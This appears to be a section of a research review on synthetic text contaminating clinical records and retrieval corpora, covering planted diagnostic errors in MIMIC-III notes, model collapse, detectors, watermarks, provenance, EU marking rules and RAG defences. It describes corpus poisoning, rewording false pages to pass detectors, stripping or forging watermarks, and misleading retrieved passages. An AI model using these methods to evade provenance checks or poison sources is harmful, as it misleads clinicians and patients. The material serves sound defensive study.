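Liu and colleagues, who defined the propagation rate for patient records, measured what happens when a later model reads a signed error. They used 300 hospital admissions, each from a different patient, from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The database predates AI-written notes, so the original notes contained no synthetic text.

The researchers planted a mild error they call a diagnostic overcall, which a cautious model may make by listing a condition as "not excluded" when no doctor was seriously considering it. For each admission, they chose a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record. Some of these diagnoses were "related", meaning they often occur with the patient's main illness, and others were "unrelated", meaning they rarely do.

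Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, then rewrote one passage in an existing note without changing its meaning, and the record with this rewritten passage was the control. To make the altered record, the same model added the diagnosis to the rewritten passage as an open possibility. The two records differed only in the added diagnosis, so AI wording could not explain a difference between their summaries.

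A second model, the reader, received each full record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. The propagation rate is the share of pairs in which the diagnosis appeared, as possible or confirmed, only in the summary of the altered record.

| Reader | Related diagnoses | Unrelated diagnoses | Rated accuracy on unaltered records (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
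| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

For the main reader, the difference between related and unrelated diagnoses could be due to chance. Summaries that repeated a diagnosis of either kind almost always still described it as a possibility. At most 0.6% of pairs had a summary that stated the diagnosis as confirmed.

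The readers followed instructions to write only from the notes and to keep any expression of doubt, so a summary that repeated the planted diagnosis was faithful to its source. The two models with the highest accuracy ratings also repeated the most planted diagnoses, perhaps because a thorough summary includes more of what is in the record. If so, a better model will not necessarily fix the problem. Liu and colleagues tested only open models that they could run on their own computers, so the rates for the strongest models of December 2026 are unknown.

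Shorter insertions were also repeated less often. When Nemotron-3.5-Lightning wrote the insertions, the main reader repeated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, compared with 16 for Qwen, and insertions of similar length had similar propagation rates.

Standard quality scores did not reveal the planted diagnoses. Liu and colleagues compared summaries from the altered and control records on five measures, including overlap with the doctor's own summary and accuracy as rated by a model. Of 70 comparisons across readers and conditions, two showed a statistically significant difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. A hospital that monitored its summarising tool with these scores would not detect the problem.

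A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record, and agreed with the automatic scoring on 22. Only 14 of the 24 insertions were true overcalls. Most of the others were plausible given the patient's record, which shows the limits of choosing diagnoses from billing codes. Seven of the 14 true overcalls had propagated, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

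The researchers deliberately chose half of the 24 pairs from cases in which the diagnosis had reappeared, so seven out of 14 should not be read as a propagation rate of 50%. The review does show that the errors that propagated were often consequential, although evidence from one clinician and seven cases is limited.

Staff may summarise the same record many times, and an error could reappear each time. If each summary had an independent 24.6% chance of including a particular overcall, the chance that at least one of five would include it would be about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because some insertions are conspicuous enough to reappear every time and others never do. If staff file a summary that includes the overcall, the diagnosis appears in two notes, and the second seems to corroborate the first. Liu and colleagues did not test repeated rounds.

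### Summaries that pile up in the record

Even accurate AI summaries can make a record harder to use. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes until these made up 5% to 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of either text copied from the human-written notes or boilerplate with no facts about the patient.

When inserted text made up half of the record, the main reading model's output was rated 0.47 points out of 5 less accurate if that text was AI summaries rather than random copied passages. This difference is about half of the variation between two runs on the same record, so a doctor reading one summary would not notice it. When inserted text made up only a tenth of the record, rated accuracy did not fall. However, when AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven reading models produced output that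 overlapped less with the doctor's own summary.

The wording of the AI text was not the cause, because when Qwen rewrote the copied notes in its own words but kept their content, the reader did about as well as with the copies. The reader wrote longer hospital-course sections with more claims when the record contained AI summaries, and a smaller share of those claims matched the doctor's account. The share that contradicted it hardly changed. A likely explanation is that the summaries repeated details the doctor had considered unimportant, and the repetition led the reader to give them more weight.

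Each inserted summary drew only on the original notes. In a real record, a model would also read earlier AI summaries, which might make the effect larger.

### Training on model-written records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied the effects of training new models on text that older models wrote. They fine-tuned a model on real clinical text and had it write a synthetic collection. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that collection alone and had it write the next one, repeating this for four generations. Because they started from a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the text and not from repeated training of one model.

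The first model was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the real text was 216,307 chest X-ray reports. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200. No report in the sample that the researchers examined mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture.

Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, deteriorated differently. The researchers trained it on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, and its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456 over the generations. Many of the new words were unrelated to medicine, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer, so a hospital that tracked only vocabulary size would have recorded the change as an improvement.

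The text generation settings may explain part of this contrast. GPT-2 sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which removes some rare words in every generation. Qwen ran with a repetition penalty, which pushes a model towards words it has not yet used.

In one experiment, a model built on Llama 2 7B wrote reports from X-ray images. Every generation of the model was trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays, and only the reports paired with them were synthetic. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The average detection rate for five important findings fell from 80% to 8%, while the rate of fabricated content stayed at about 20%. By the final generation, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique.

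The 40.3% is better evidence of the direction of the change than of the exact rate, because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another, the share of all X-rays in which the model reports it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. One of the counts may have included phrases such as "no pneumothorax".

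He and colleagues also had two physicians edit 100 synthetic discharge summaries until they were fit to use, without knowing which generation of model had written each one. The physicians changed 56.8% of the text from the first model, which had learned from real summaries, and 65.4% of the text from the second. For the third and fourth generations, they changed 87.6% and kept less than 22% of what the model had written. The researchers conclude that the documents were clinically useless after two generations.

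The exercise does not show human review failing in practice, though they also argue that it does. The physicians found the text unacceptable and rewrote most of it. A tired doctor with a full waiting room might not do the same, but the experiment did not test that.

### Three remedies

He and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the decline, using GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. In the first, they replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of each generation's synthetic reports with real ones. In the second, they used more synthetic text, reaching 25,000 reports by the fourth generation. In the third, they filtered for quality, keeping the 75% of synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favouring the most unusual real reports so that rare cases would survive.

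The table gives the perplexity of the fourth-generation models on real reports (lower is better). The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4, a figure calculated from the 39-fold increase given in the paper.

| Training text in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to five times as much | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.19 |
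| 25% real, with quality filter | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

Adding more synthetic text did not help. It may not have made things worse either, because the figure of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209.0, and the models trained on more text ended with a larger vocabulary (84 words compared with 62).

The first 25% of real text produced nearly all the benefit on this measure. He and colleagues nevertheless suggest that 50% to 75% may be necessary, and the low variety of the output supports them. With 25% real text and no filter, the fourth-generation reports contained only 43 different words. The filter raised this to 93 and kept medical terms at 64.7% of their original density instead of 48.8%. Both vocabularies are tiny compared with that of real reports, so a model can predict real reports fairly well and still write reports that are nearly identical to each other.

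The filter also cannot detect a false statement. It measures how closely a report resembles real ones, and a fluent note that records the wrong drug would resemble them very closely.

### How closely the experiment resembles a hospital

Most of these results come from a harsher training loop than any hospital's. Except in the mixing tests, each generation was trained only on synthetic text. Hospitals keep their old notes, and keeping the original data makes model collapse far less likely. The experiments also had no clinician correcting the training text between generations. Physicians edited the summaries only to assess them.

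The models were also weak. Even the discharge summaries from the model trained on real text needed changes to more than half of their characters, while physicians in the Californian pilot typically changed 9% of the words in a scribe's draft. The gap is far too wide to be explained by the difference between counting characters and counting words. He and colleagues tested the remedies on clinical text only with GPT-2, so their percentages can't be assumed to work for a current model.

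GPT-2 wrote its X-ray reports without any patient or image to describe, while a scribe hears a new consultation every time. That new information may not be enough to keep the scribe's notes varied. The image model had real X-rays in every generation and still ended up writing almost the same report for all of them. Real input does not help much if the model learns from reports that don't reflect it.

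A hospital could come closest to the closed loop if it trained a model only on recent notes. If clinicians change about a tenth of the words in a model's draft, most of the text in those notes is still written by a model. Mixing in older notes would help with long-established diseases if the hospital had provenance labels showing which notes a model drafted. Older notes would not help with a drug approved after the scribes arrived, because they do not mention it.

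## Filtering and provenance before text enters a corpus

The operator of a question-answering system decides which documents go into its corpus. A hospital might admit only national guidelines, while a model developer might use software to reject pages that look machine-written. Checking each document once, rather than again for every question, limits the work. But usually nobody knows at this stage whether a document is true, so most checks rely on who published it or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

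### Lists of trusted publishers

The simplest check is a list of acceptable publishers, such as guideline bodies, indexed journals and courts. The operator writes the list, and software admits only documents from those publishers. Nobody assesses the text itself. The list keeps out most pages from content farms.

A list of approved publishers fails when one of them publishes something false, as *Cureus* did with its article on bixonimania and a federal court did with Judge Neals's opinion. A waiting period helps with some errors. Neals withdrew his opinion after 23 days, so a rule admitting only documents at least a month old would have excluded it. But the same rule would have admitted the *Cureus* article, which stood for sixteen months, and it would keep a court's new filing deadline out of the system for a month. The quarantine that Westlaw and Lexis apply to invented cases works only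 after someone has spotted them.

A short list of sources also leaves some questions uncovered. In the Stanford test of legal tools, Ask Practical Law AI searched only its owner's guidance articles. It gave incomplete answers to most questions and still hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an open corpus has a relevant passage for 900 of 1,000 questions and a curated one for 700. The system gets 5% of questions wrong when it has a sound passage and 15% when it has none. With the curated corpus it makes 35 + 45 = 80 errors. With the open one it makes 45 + 15 = 60, plus any caused by contamination. Curation reduces errors only if contamination would add more than 20 errors among the 900 covered questions, or about 2.2%. If the system declined to answer whenever it found no passage, the curated corpus would produce only 35 errors, but 300 questions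 would go unanswered.

### Detectors of machine writing

A detector takes a text and returns a score for how likely it is that a model wrote it. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure perplexity, because models tend to choose predictable words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives examples of habits that detection software can pick up, such as frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly". The operator then sets a threshold score for removing documents. Raising it removes fewer human documents but lets more synthetic ones through.

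Detectors can misjudge edited, translated and specialist texts. An editor can remove a model's stylistic habits from a leaflet but leave in a wrong dose. An accurate leaflet written by a person may read as machine-written after software translates it. Drug information and summaries of statutes are full of stock phrases, so a specialist's own prose can be as predictable as a model's. Hamamoto (2026) adds in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* that detectors get weaker as models improve and have a well-documented bias against people writing English as a second language. In a medical corpus, that bias would count against research from particular countries. OpenAI shelved its own text classifier in 2023 because it was not accurate enough, according to Information Age.

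A detector's error rate on student essays or news stories may not hold for clinical abstracts. An operator can measure the false-positive rate by running the detector on documents of the same kind from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because people wrote nearly all of them. If the detector flags 100 of 10,000 such documents, the rate is 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Measuring how often the detector misses machine-written text takes more work, because someone has to generate documents of the right kind and then edit and translate them as real authors would.

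Even with a perfect detector, the operator would still have to decide how much machine involvement is too much. By the estimate described earlier, about 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of a model's help. A filter that rejected them all would leave the corpus with little recent biomedical research.

### A detector applied to a million documents

In this example with invented numbers, a corpus has a million documents. 5% of them are synthetic, and a fifth of the synthetic ones are false. A detector catches 90% of the synthetic text and wrongly flags 1% of the human text. The operator deletes everything the detector flags.

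| Documents | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 950,000 | 9,500 | 940,500 |
| Synthetic and true | 40,000 | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| Synthetic and false | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 54,500 | 945,500 |

The filter removes nine tenths of the false synthetic documents, but these make up only about one in six of the documents it deletes. Two thirds of the deleted documents are accurate synthetic text, and the rest were written by people.

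The filter leaves almost all human errors in the corpus. If 2% of the human documents are also false, that is 19,000 documents, and the filter happens to remove 190 of them. The total number of false documents falls from 29,000 to 19,810, or from 2.9% of the corpus to 2.1%. The filter also deletes nearly five accurate documents for every false one.

A document's origin is a weak proxy for its accuracy. Removing machine-written text lowers the share of false documents only to the extent that machine-written documents in the corpus are false more often than human-written ones. The hypothetical rates used here are 20% for machine-written documents and 2% for human-written ones. But in the NAVER experiment described earlier, the model's summaries were more accurate than the web pages they drew on.

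The 90% figure also holds only if the detector catches true and false documents equally well. Someone who plants a false page can run it through the same detector and reword it until it passes. A careless author who submits a model's draft unedited is much easier to catch, so a detector probably protects better against accidental contamination than against data poisoning.

Having a person review the flagged documents instead of deleting them would save the accurate ones, but reviewing 54,500 documents at five minutes each would take more than 4,500 hours.

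### How a watermark gets into a text

A watermark is a signal that a model's developer puts into the text as the model writes it, so detecting it doesn't require guesswork about style. Suppose a model is writing a leaflet, has reached the words "If you feel unwell, you should", and gives "call" and "contact" equal probability. Normally, software picks between them using a random number. With a watermark, it instead uses a number that looks random but is computed from a secret key and the last few words. Anyone who holds the key can later recompute the number at each such point and check whether the word on the page is the one it would have selected.

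A single match is not evidence of a watermark, because unmarked text matches the key about half the time. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, and four match in the unmarked version. Unmarked text would match seven or more times about 3.5% of the time, so a detector allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of human text could not flag this paragraph. With eight times as much text and the same proportion of matches, 56 out of 64, the chance that unmarked text would match at least that often is below one in a billion.

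Developers differ in how they steer the choice of words. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes an early method from 2023 that splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step and makes the green ones slightly more likely. Newer methods leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace only the source of randomness.

The best-known deployed watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024 and has released as open source. It chooses each word through a tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, scores them with secret functions and keeps the winners, repeating this through 30 layers by default. The chosen words tend to have high scores, and the detector checks the average score over the whole text. Hamamoto reports that in a trial on about 20 million Gemini replies, the thumbs-up rate changed by only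 0.01%. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method.

A language model can watermark its text only where it has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which the only right continuation is "Mathematica". A dose, a statute's number or the name of a case leaves no choice either. Removing a watermark takes extensive rewriting, so if someone copies a watermarked leaflet on methotrexate and changes "week" to "day", the watermark will survive even though the leaflet is now dangerous.

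### How often detectors find the mark

In October 2026, OpenAI published results from its own tests of its watermark, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where word choice is less free. Mistral, also testing its own product, reported on 2 December that its new method detected 91% to 95% of marked 256-token responses at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, better than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain.

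RAG systems often split documents into passages of about 100 words, which is shorter than any text in OpenAI's test. An operator should therefore check the whole document before splitting it and copy the result to every passage.

Editing weakens the mark quickly. Hamamoto cites press reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut textGrain's detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and Rijo's headline figure is 17% after a quarter of the words changed. This is partly because each check depends on several words. Suppose a check uses a word and the three before it, and an editor changes a quarter of the words at random. All four words would survive in only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of places. In the example with 64 places, about 20 would keep the mark and the rest would match only by chance, for a total of around 40 matches. Unmarked text reaches that total about 3% of the time, so the document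 would usually escape detection at a 1% limit.

A watermark filter with a 17% detection rate would remove only 1,700 of the 10,000 false synthetic documents in the hypothetical corpus, even if all of them originally carried a watermark.

Paraphrasing by another model can also remove a watermark. Hamamoto describes a benchmark, *Mark My Words*, in which paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 removed the watermark more than 60% of the time, even with the best scheme tested. Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarks at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told Search Engine Journal that not every paraphrase works and that removing the watermark from a long document takes more than light paraphrasing.

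*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a different type of watermark, which the model adds by following instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to produce three kinds of mark and then altered its responses. Before any changes, the chance that a marked text scored higher than an unmarked one was at least 99%, where 50% is guessing. Translating the text into French and back left it at 93% or more. Summarising the text and expanding the summary again reduced it to 89%, 76% and 60% for the three kinds. Content sites summarise other people's pages, so this is a likely way for marks to disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Even 89% is too low for filtering a large corpus, where a small false-positive rate wrongly removes thousands of human documents.

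Many synthetic documents never had a mark. Nobody can enforce marking on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the European Union, and companies that build on its models have to turn the mark on themselves. Claude's mark applies worldwide, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that it may be missing on six older models if a developer has changed the settings that control randomness. A company that makes a medical scribe might well change them to get more consistent notes.

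Access to the detectors is another obstacle. Each developer has its own key, so an operator needs a separate detector for each. In early December 2026, Anthropic offered its detector to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to selected companies checking their own output. OpenAI was admitting approved researchers and expert organisations. An ordinary legal publisher could not count on access to either detector. If a publisher could use five detectors, each with an independent 1% false-positive rate, together they would flag 4.9% of human documents, or about 46,600 in the invented corpus. If each had Mistral's 0.1% rate, they would flag about 4,700.

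A watermark also doesn't prove who wrote the content. If a doctor writes an article and has Claude translate it, the whole translation is marked. Anthropic therefore describes a detected mark as a sign that Claude may have processed the content, even if someone else wrote it. Attackers can also forge marks. Hamamoto cites researchers who closely approximated a secret watermarking rule for under $50, enough to put one company's mark on another's text. Brookings expected watermarks to help mainly with output from popular models and to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

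### Signed records and labels in patient notes

Software that creates a file can attach a record of where the content came from and how it was made, and sign the record with a private cryptographic key. This record is separate from the wording of the text. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed content. The common standard for these records is C2PA, named after the coalition of companies that developed it.

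The signature establishes only who vouched for the file. If a court had signed Neals's opinion, the signature would have been valid. OpenAI notes that uploads, format changes and screenshots can all strip the record. Software that builds a corpus usually extracts the words from a file and discards the rest, so an operator has to read the record during extraction and store it with each passage.

In patient records, a single sentence may need its own provenance label. The diagnoses that Liu and colleagues planted in hospital notes were typically 16 words or fewer, too short for a watermark to be detected. So the record system has to save the label when the model writes the sentence.

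A useful label would give the model's name and version and identify the recording or letter the text was based on. When a clinician edits the draft, the system would record which sentences changed and who signed the result. A later summary would keep the label and link to the original note. For the London man whose GP record falsely listed diabetes, a link from the summary to the hospital's letter would have let anyone who doubted the diagnosis see that the letter recorded tonsillitis.

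Copying text into another note can lose the record of where it came from. A clinician's signature is also ambiguous, because the clinician may have checked an unchanged sentence, or nobody may have read it. It is also unclear how a summarising model should treat a label that marks a sentence as machine-drafted. If the model gives every labelled sentence less weight, it may drop a genuine allergy along with a false one. Researchers could test this by repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment with labels on the planted sentences and on some true ones.

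### The European duty to mark text

Most of these marks exist because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted by CREATe). Companies may use methods other than watermarks to comply. Hamamoto puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

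The duty to mark generated text took effect on 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Both dates have passed. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that nobody has to mark text generated before 2 August. The rules therefore do not cover several years of synthetic text already in journals and on the web.

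The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. The code has one section for providers, who mark the output, and one for deployers, the organisations that use it. By 18 November, the Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the provider section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed, while xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list.

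Very short text is exempt. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, put the threshold at 200 tokens. Most answers to questions about a dose or a deadline are shorter than that, and so are many entries in patient records.

Deployers have a separate duty to tell readers that a model wrote a text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally covers only published text that informs the public on certain topics, which CEPA says include public health. It does not apply if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. A journal article that an editor has approved would probably need no visible label, and the duty does not cover unpublished patient notes.

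Other countries' rules do not fill the gaps. The United States has no federal requirement, and CEPA notes that California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. China requires visible labels.

### Whether filtering improves answers

Counting the synthetic documents a filter removes does not show whether users get fewer wrong answers. The NAVER experiment comes closest to showing this, because Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 1,000 questions with and without synthetic pages. The change in accuracy from taking those pages out is the effect of a perfect filter, one that removes every synthetic page and no human-written ones. The table shows this change in percentage points when BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranks the pages.

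| Pages removed | Share of pool before removal | BM25 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 33% | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| Summaries | 50% | −0.9 | −2.5 |
| Summaries | 67% | +0.5 | −1.8 |
| Deliberately false pages | 33% | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Deliberately false pages | 50% | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Deliberately false pages | 67% | +2.6 | +0.5 |

Removing the summaries made answers slightly worse in five of six cases. Removing false pages usually helped, but by no more than 2.6 points, even when they had made up two thirds of the pool. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The questions were also general, with several good pages for each. For a rare drug, removing a false page or wrongly removing an accurate one could matter far more.

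Yu and colleagues recommend screening pages before they enter an index, partly with "perplexity filters", but they did not test this. They had instructed the model to keep its false pages fluent, and they say these pages pass statistical filters. The quality filter that He and colleagues applied to X-ray reports had a similar weakness.

### Counting independent sources and recalling errors

Provenance is still worth recording because it can reveal things that the text alone cannot, such as how many independent sources support a claim. In the earlier example of a drug for newborns, 20 of the 21 pages with the wrong dose were summaries of the remaining page. If each summary recorded the page it came from, software could group those 21 pages as one source and report that two independent sources disagree. It could not determine which dose was right, but it could show both to a pharmacist instead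 of reporting a majority of 21 to one.

Watermarks and most signed records identify the tool that produced a text but do not list what the tool read, so they are not enough to count independent sources. Two pages with Claude's mark may draw on entirely different studies, and different people may copy the same mistake.

Yu and colleagues propose "provenance graphs", which would link pages to their sources and flag fluent text that gives sources for few of its claims. This is also untested, and text with invented references would easily pass a simple count of citations, so the software would have to confirm that each source exists and contains the claim.

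The other use is recall. Drug companies keep batch numbers to trace faulty batches, and a corpus can do something similar by giving each document a permanent identifier and a list of the documents it used. When a journal retracts an article, software follows these links to all summaries that relied on it and removes or flags them. If the operator also logs which passages went into each answer, it can find and notify the people who received the error. For the *Cureus* article, such a search could have reached copies and summaries that the retraction notice never would.

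A recall reaches only documents whose authors recorded their sources honestly, so it will do little against an attacker. It also cannot remove a claim from a model that has already learned it. But a developer who kept records of the training corpus can find out which models were trained on the retracted article and test them for the error.

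## Checking claims and citations in the answer

An operator can still keep a false page from misleading users after the retriever has found it. The reader model can weigh the page against other passages or decline to answer, and software or a person can check the draft before a user relies on it.

### Detectors, warnings and votes

The 2023 experiment in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* tested three early defences. The accuracy figures below are for GPT-3.5 on the general questions.

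The first defence was a classifier that labelled each retrieved passage as human or synthetic. When the researchers trained it on false documents like those in the test, it scored a synthetic passage above a human one 91% to 99.7% of the time. When they trained it on other GPT-3 text about Wikipedia topics, it did so only 51% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower range is more realistic, because an operator seldom knows which model wrote a false page or how.

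The second defence was a warning in the prompt that a few passages might be deliberately misleading. For the third, the researchers split the passages into groups, had a reader answer from each group separately, and took the most common answer.

| False document | Correct, no defence | Correct, warning | Correct, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article supporting a false answer | 30.1% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
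| Real passage edited to give a false answer | 27.3% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| False answer restated ten times | 23.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |

The same system scored 37.1% with a clean corpus, so voting recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy. Some of that gain may come from voting itself, and the results do not include a vote on the clean corpus that could rule this out. Voting also requires a separate model call for each group.

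*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) builds on the same idea to give a guarantee. If each passage is in its own group, a false passage can change only one vote. Suppose ten clean passages give six votes to the right answer and one to a particular wrong one. Replacing two of them with false passages can at worst make the count four to three.

The guarantee depends on most of the relevant passages being accurate. If a search returns ten summaries of one wrong page, voting reproduces the error. Voting can also reject the only accurate page on a rare drug because inaccurate pages outnumber it.

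A simple vote may also suppress an answer that is right in a different context, such as the daily methotrexate schedule for some cancers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) addresses this by giving each document to a separate model, having the models debate, and using another model to combine the results. The final response can then include several correct answers to an ambiguous question while leaving out misinformation. This method worked better than the alternatives in tests on general questions, but it requires even more model calls than voting.

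### Permission to distrust the documents

Changing the instructions is easy, and it helped 2026 models more than the warning helped GPT-3.5. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a false answer, then counted how often models switched to that answer on trivia questions they had got right without documents. They tested a strict instruction to follow the documents even if they seemed mistaken, and a permissive one that let the model rely on its own knowledge.

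GPT-5.6 switched to the false answer in about 20% of cases under the strict instruction and 8% under the permissive one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 16% and 6%. The permissive instruction did not make the models worse at using accurate documents. When given accurate documents, GPT-5.6 was right 91.0% of the time under the strict instruction and 93.6% under the permissive one, and Claude's scores differed by less than one percentage point.

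The models could mostly answer these questions from memory, so the results do not show whether permission also makes them ignore genuine updates. Zhou and colleagues tested for this in two small models by counting how often accurate documents corrected a wrong answer. They found no clear difference between the instructions, but the test was too small to rule one out.

### Declining to answer

A system that detects a conflict can tell the user about it. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) estimates how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer, then combines the estimates into an uncertainty score. Depending on the score, the model answers directly, answers while acknowledging the conflict, or declines. When two sources disagree on the newborn's dose, acknowledging the conflict or declining is safer than confidently choosing one.

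Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested abstention in six open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one accurate web page and one false one. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results do not describe the strongest models of December 2026.

| Pages supplied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Accurate page | 91.6% |
| False page | 42.5% |
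| Accurate page, then false page | 82.5% |
| False page, then accurate page | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. All six models did better with the accurate page first, but in the experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the accurate page second. An operator therefore cannot rely on one fixed order. Running each question in both orders would double the cost but show which answers depend on the order.

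The obvious rule is to answer only when the model is confident, but it failed where it was needed most. When models had only the false page, answering just the most confident half of the questions gave slightly lower accuracy than answering all of them. Han and colleagues therefore trained a second program to estimate *r*, the chance that an answer is confidently wrong, and combined it with the model's confidence *c*:

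score = 0.5 × c − 0.5 × r

An answer with 95% confidence and an 80% estimated chance of being confidently wrong scores 0.075. One with 70% confidence and a 10% chance scores 0.3, so the system would answer that question first. When the system was given only the false page, this rule raised accuracy on the half of the questions it answered by 20.4 percentage points compared with ranking by confidence alone. When it was given the false page first and the accurate one second, the gain was 10.4 points.

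Those gains depended on losing half the answers and on training a separate program for each arrangement of pages. The program for false pages was trained only on cases with a false page, but in real use the arrangement is unknown. When the researchers trained the program on other arrangements, it was no better than the model's own confidence at picking out wrong answers.

### Checking each claim against the retrieved text

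Software can also check a finished draft one claim at a time. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) first splits an answer into short claims, such as "ibuprofen may cause stomach bleeding". A checking model then compares each claim with the retrieved passages and labels it supported, contradicted or neither. The operator can delete or flag any claim without support.

Checking claims is cheap enough to do for every answer. Small models trained to imitate GPT-4.1 took about 0.3 seconds per claim and cost $0.0004, while GPT-4.1 itself took 2.1 seconds and cost $0.02. At those rates, checking an answer with five claims costs a fifth of a cent with the small models and ten cents with GPT-4.1.

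The small models matched GPT-4.1's labels 87% of the time but were much worse at recognising contradictions. There they scored only 41% on F1, a measure that combines recall (the share of errors found) with precision (the share of flags that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even a perfect checker of this kind misses errors that the answer copies from its sources, because it treats the retrieved passages as true. If a false page recommends taking methotrexate every day for arthritis and the answer repeats this, the checker correctly reports that the source supports the claim. Such an answer scores higher when the reader follows its sources more closely. Most of the wrong conclusions that GPT-5 drew from false health pages would have passed a support check.

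Support checks are therefore good at catching claims that a model adds to its sources, but almost useless for catching false text in the sources themselves. Catching that requires evidence from outside the retrieved passages.

### Screening answers with a knowledge graph

One possible outside source is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between terms, for example that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned the training corpus described in an earlier section, used such graphs to screen their models' output. Their software extracts the medical claims from an answer, matches the terms to entries in the graph, and looks for the claimed relation. If the graph doesn't contain that relation, the software flags the text as possible misinformation.

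The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 of 85.7%. Those figures imply a precision of about 80%, close to the 81.3% that *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports. For every 100 harmful passages, the screen would catch about 92, miss about 8 and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones. If harmful passages were much rarer than in the test, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, the screen works with any language model in nearly real time and runs on consumer-grade hardware.

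True claims can be missing from a graph too. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* warns that medical graphs are costly to maintain and may lag behind clinical knowledge. Alber's screen could not distinguish a newly discovered drug interaction from an invented one if neither were in the graph. The screen is therefore likely to raise the most false alarms on rare diseases and seldom-used drugs, where users most need a check.

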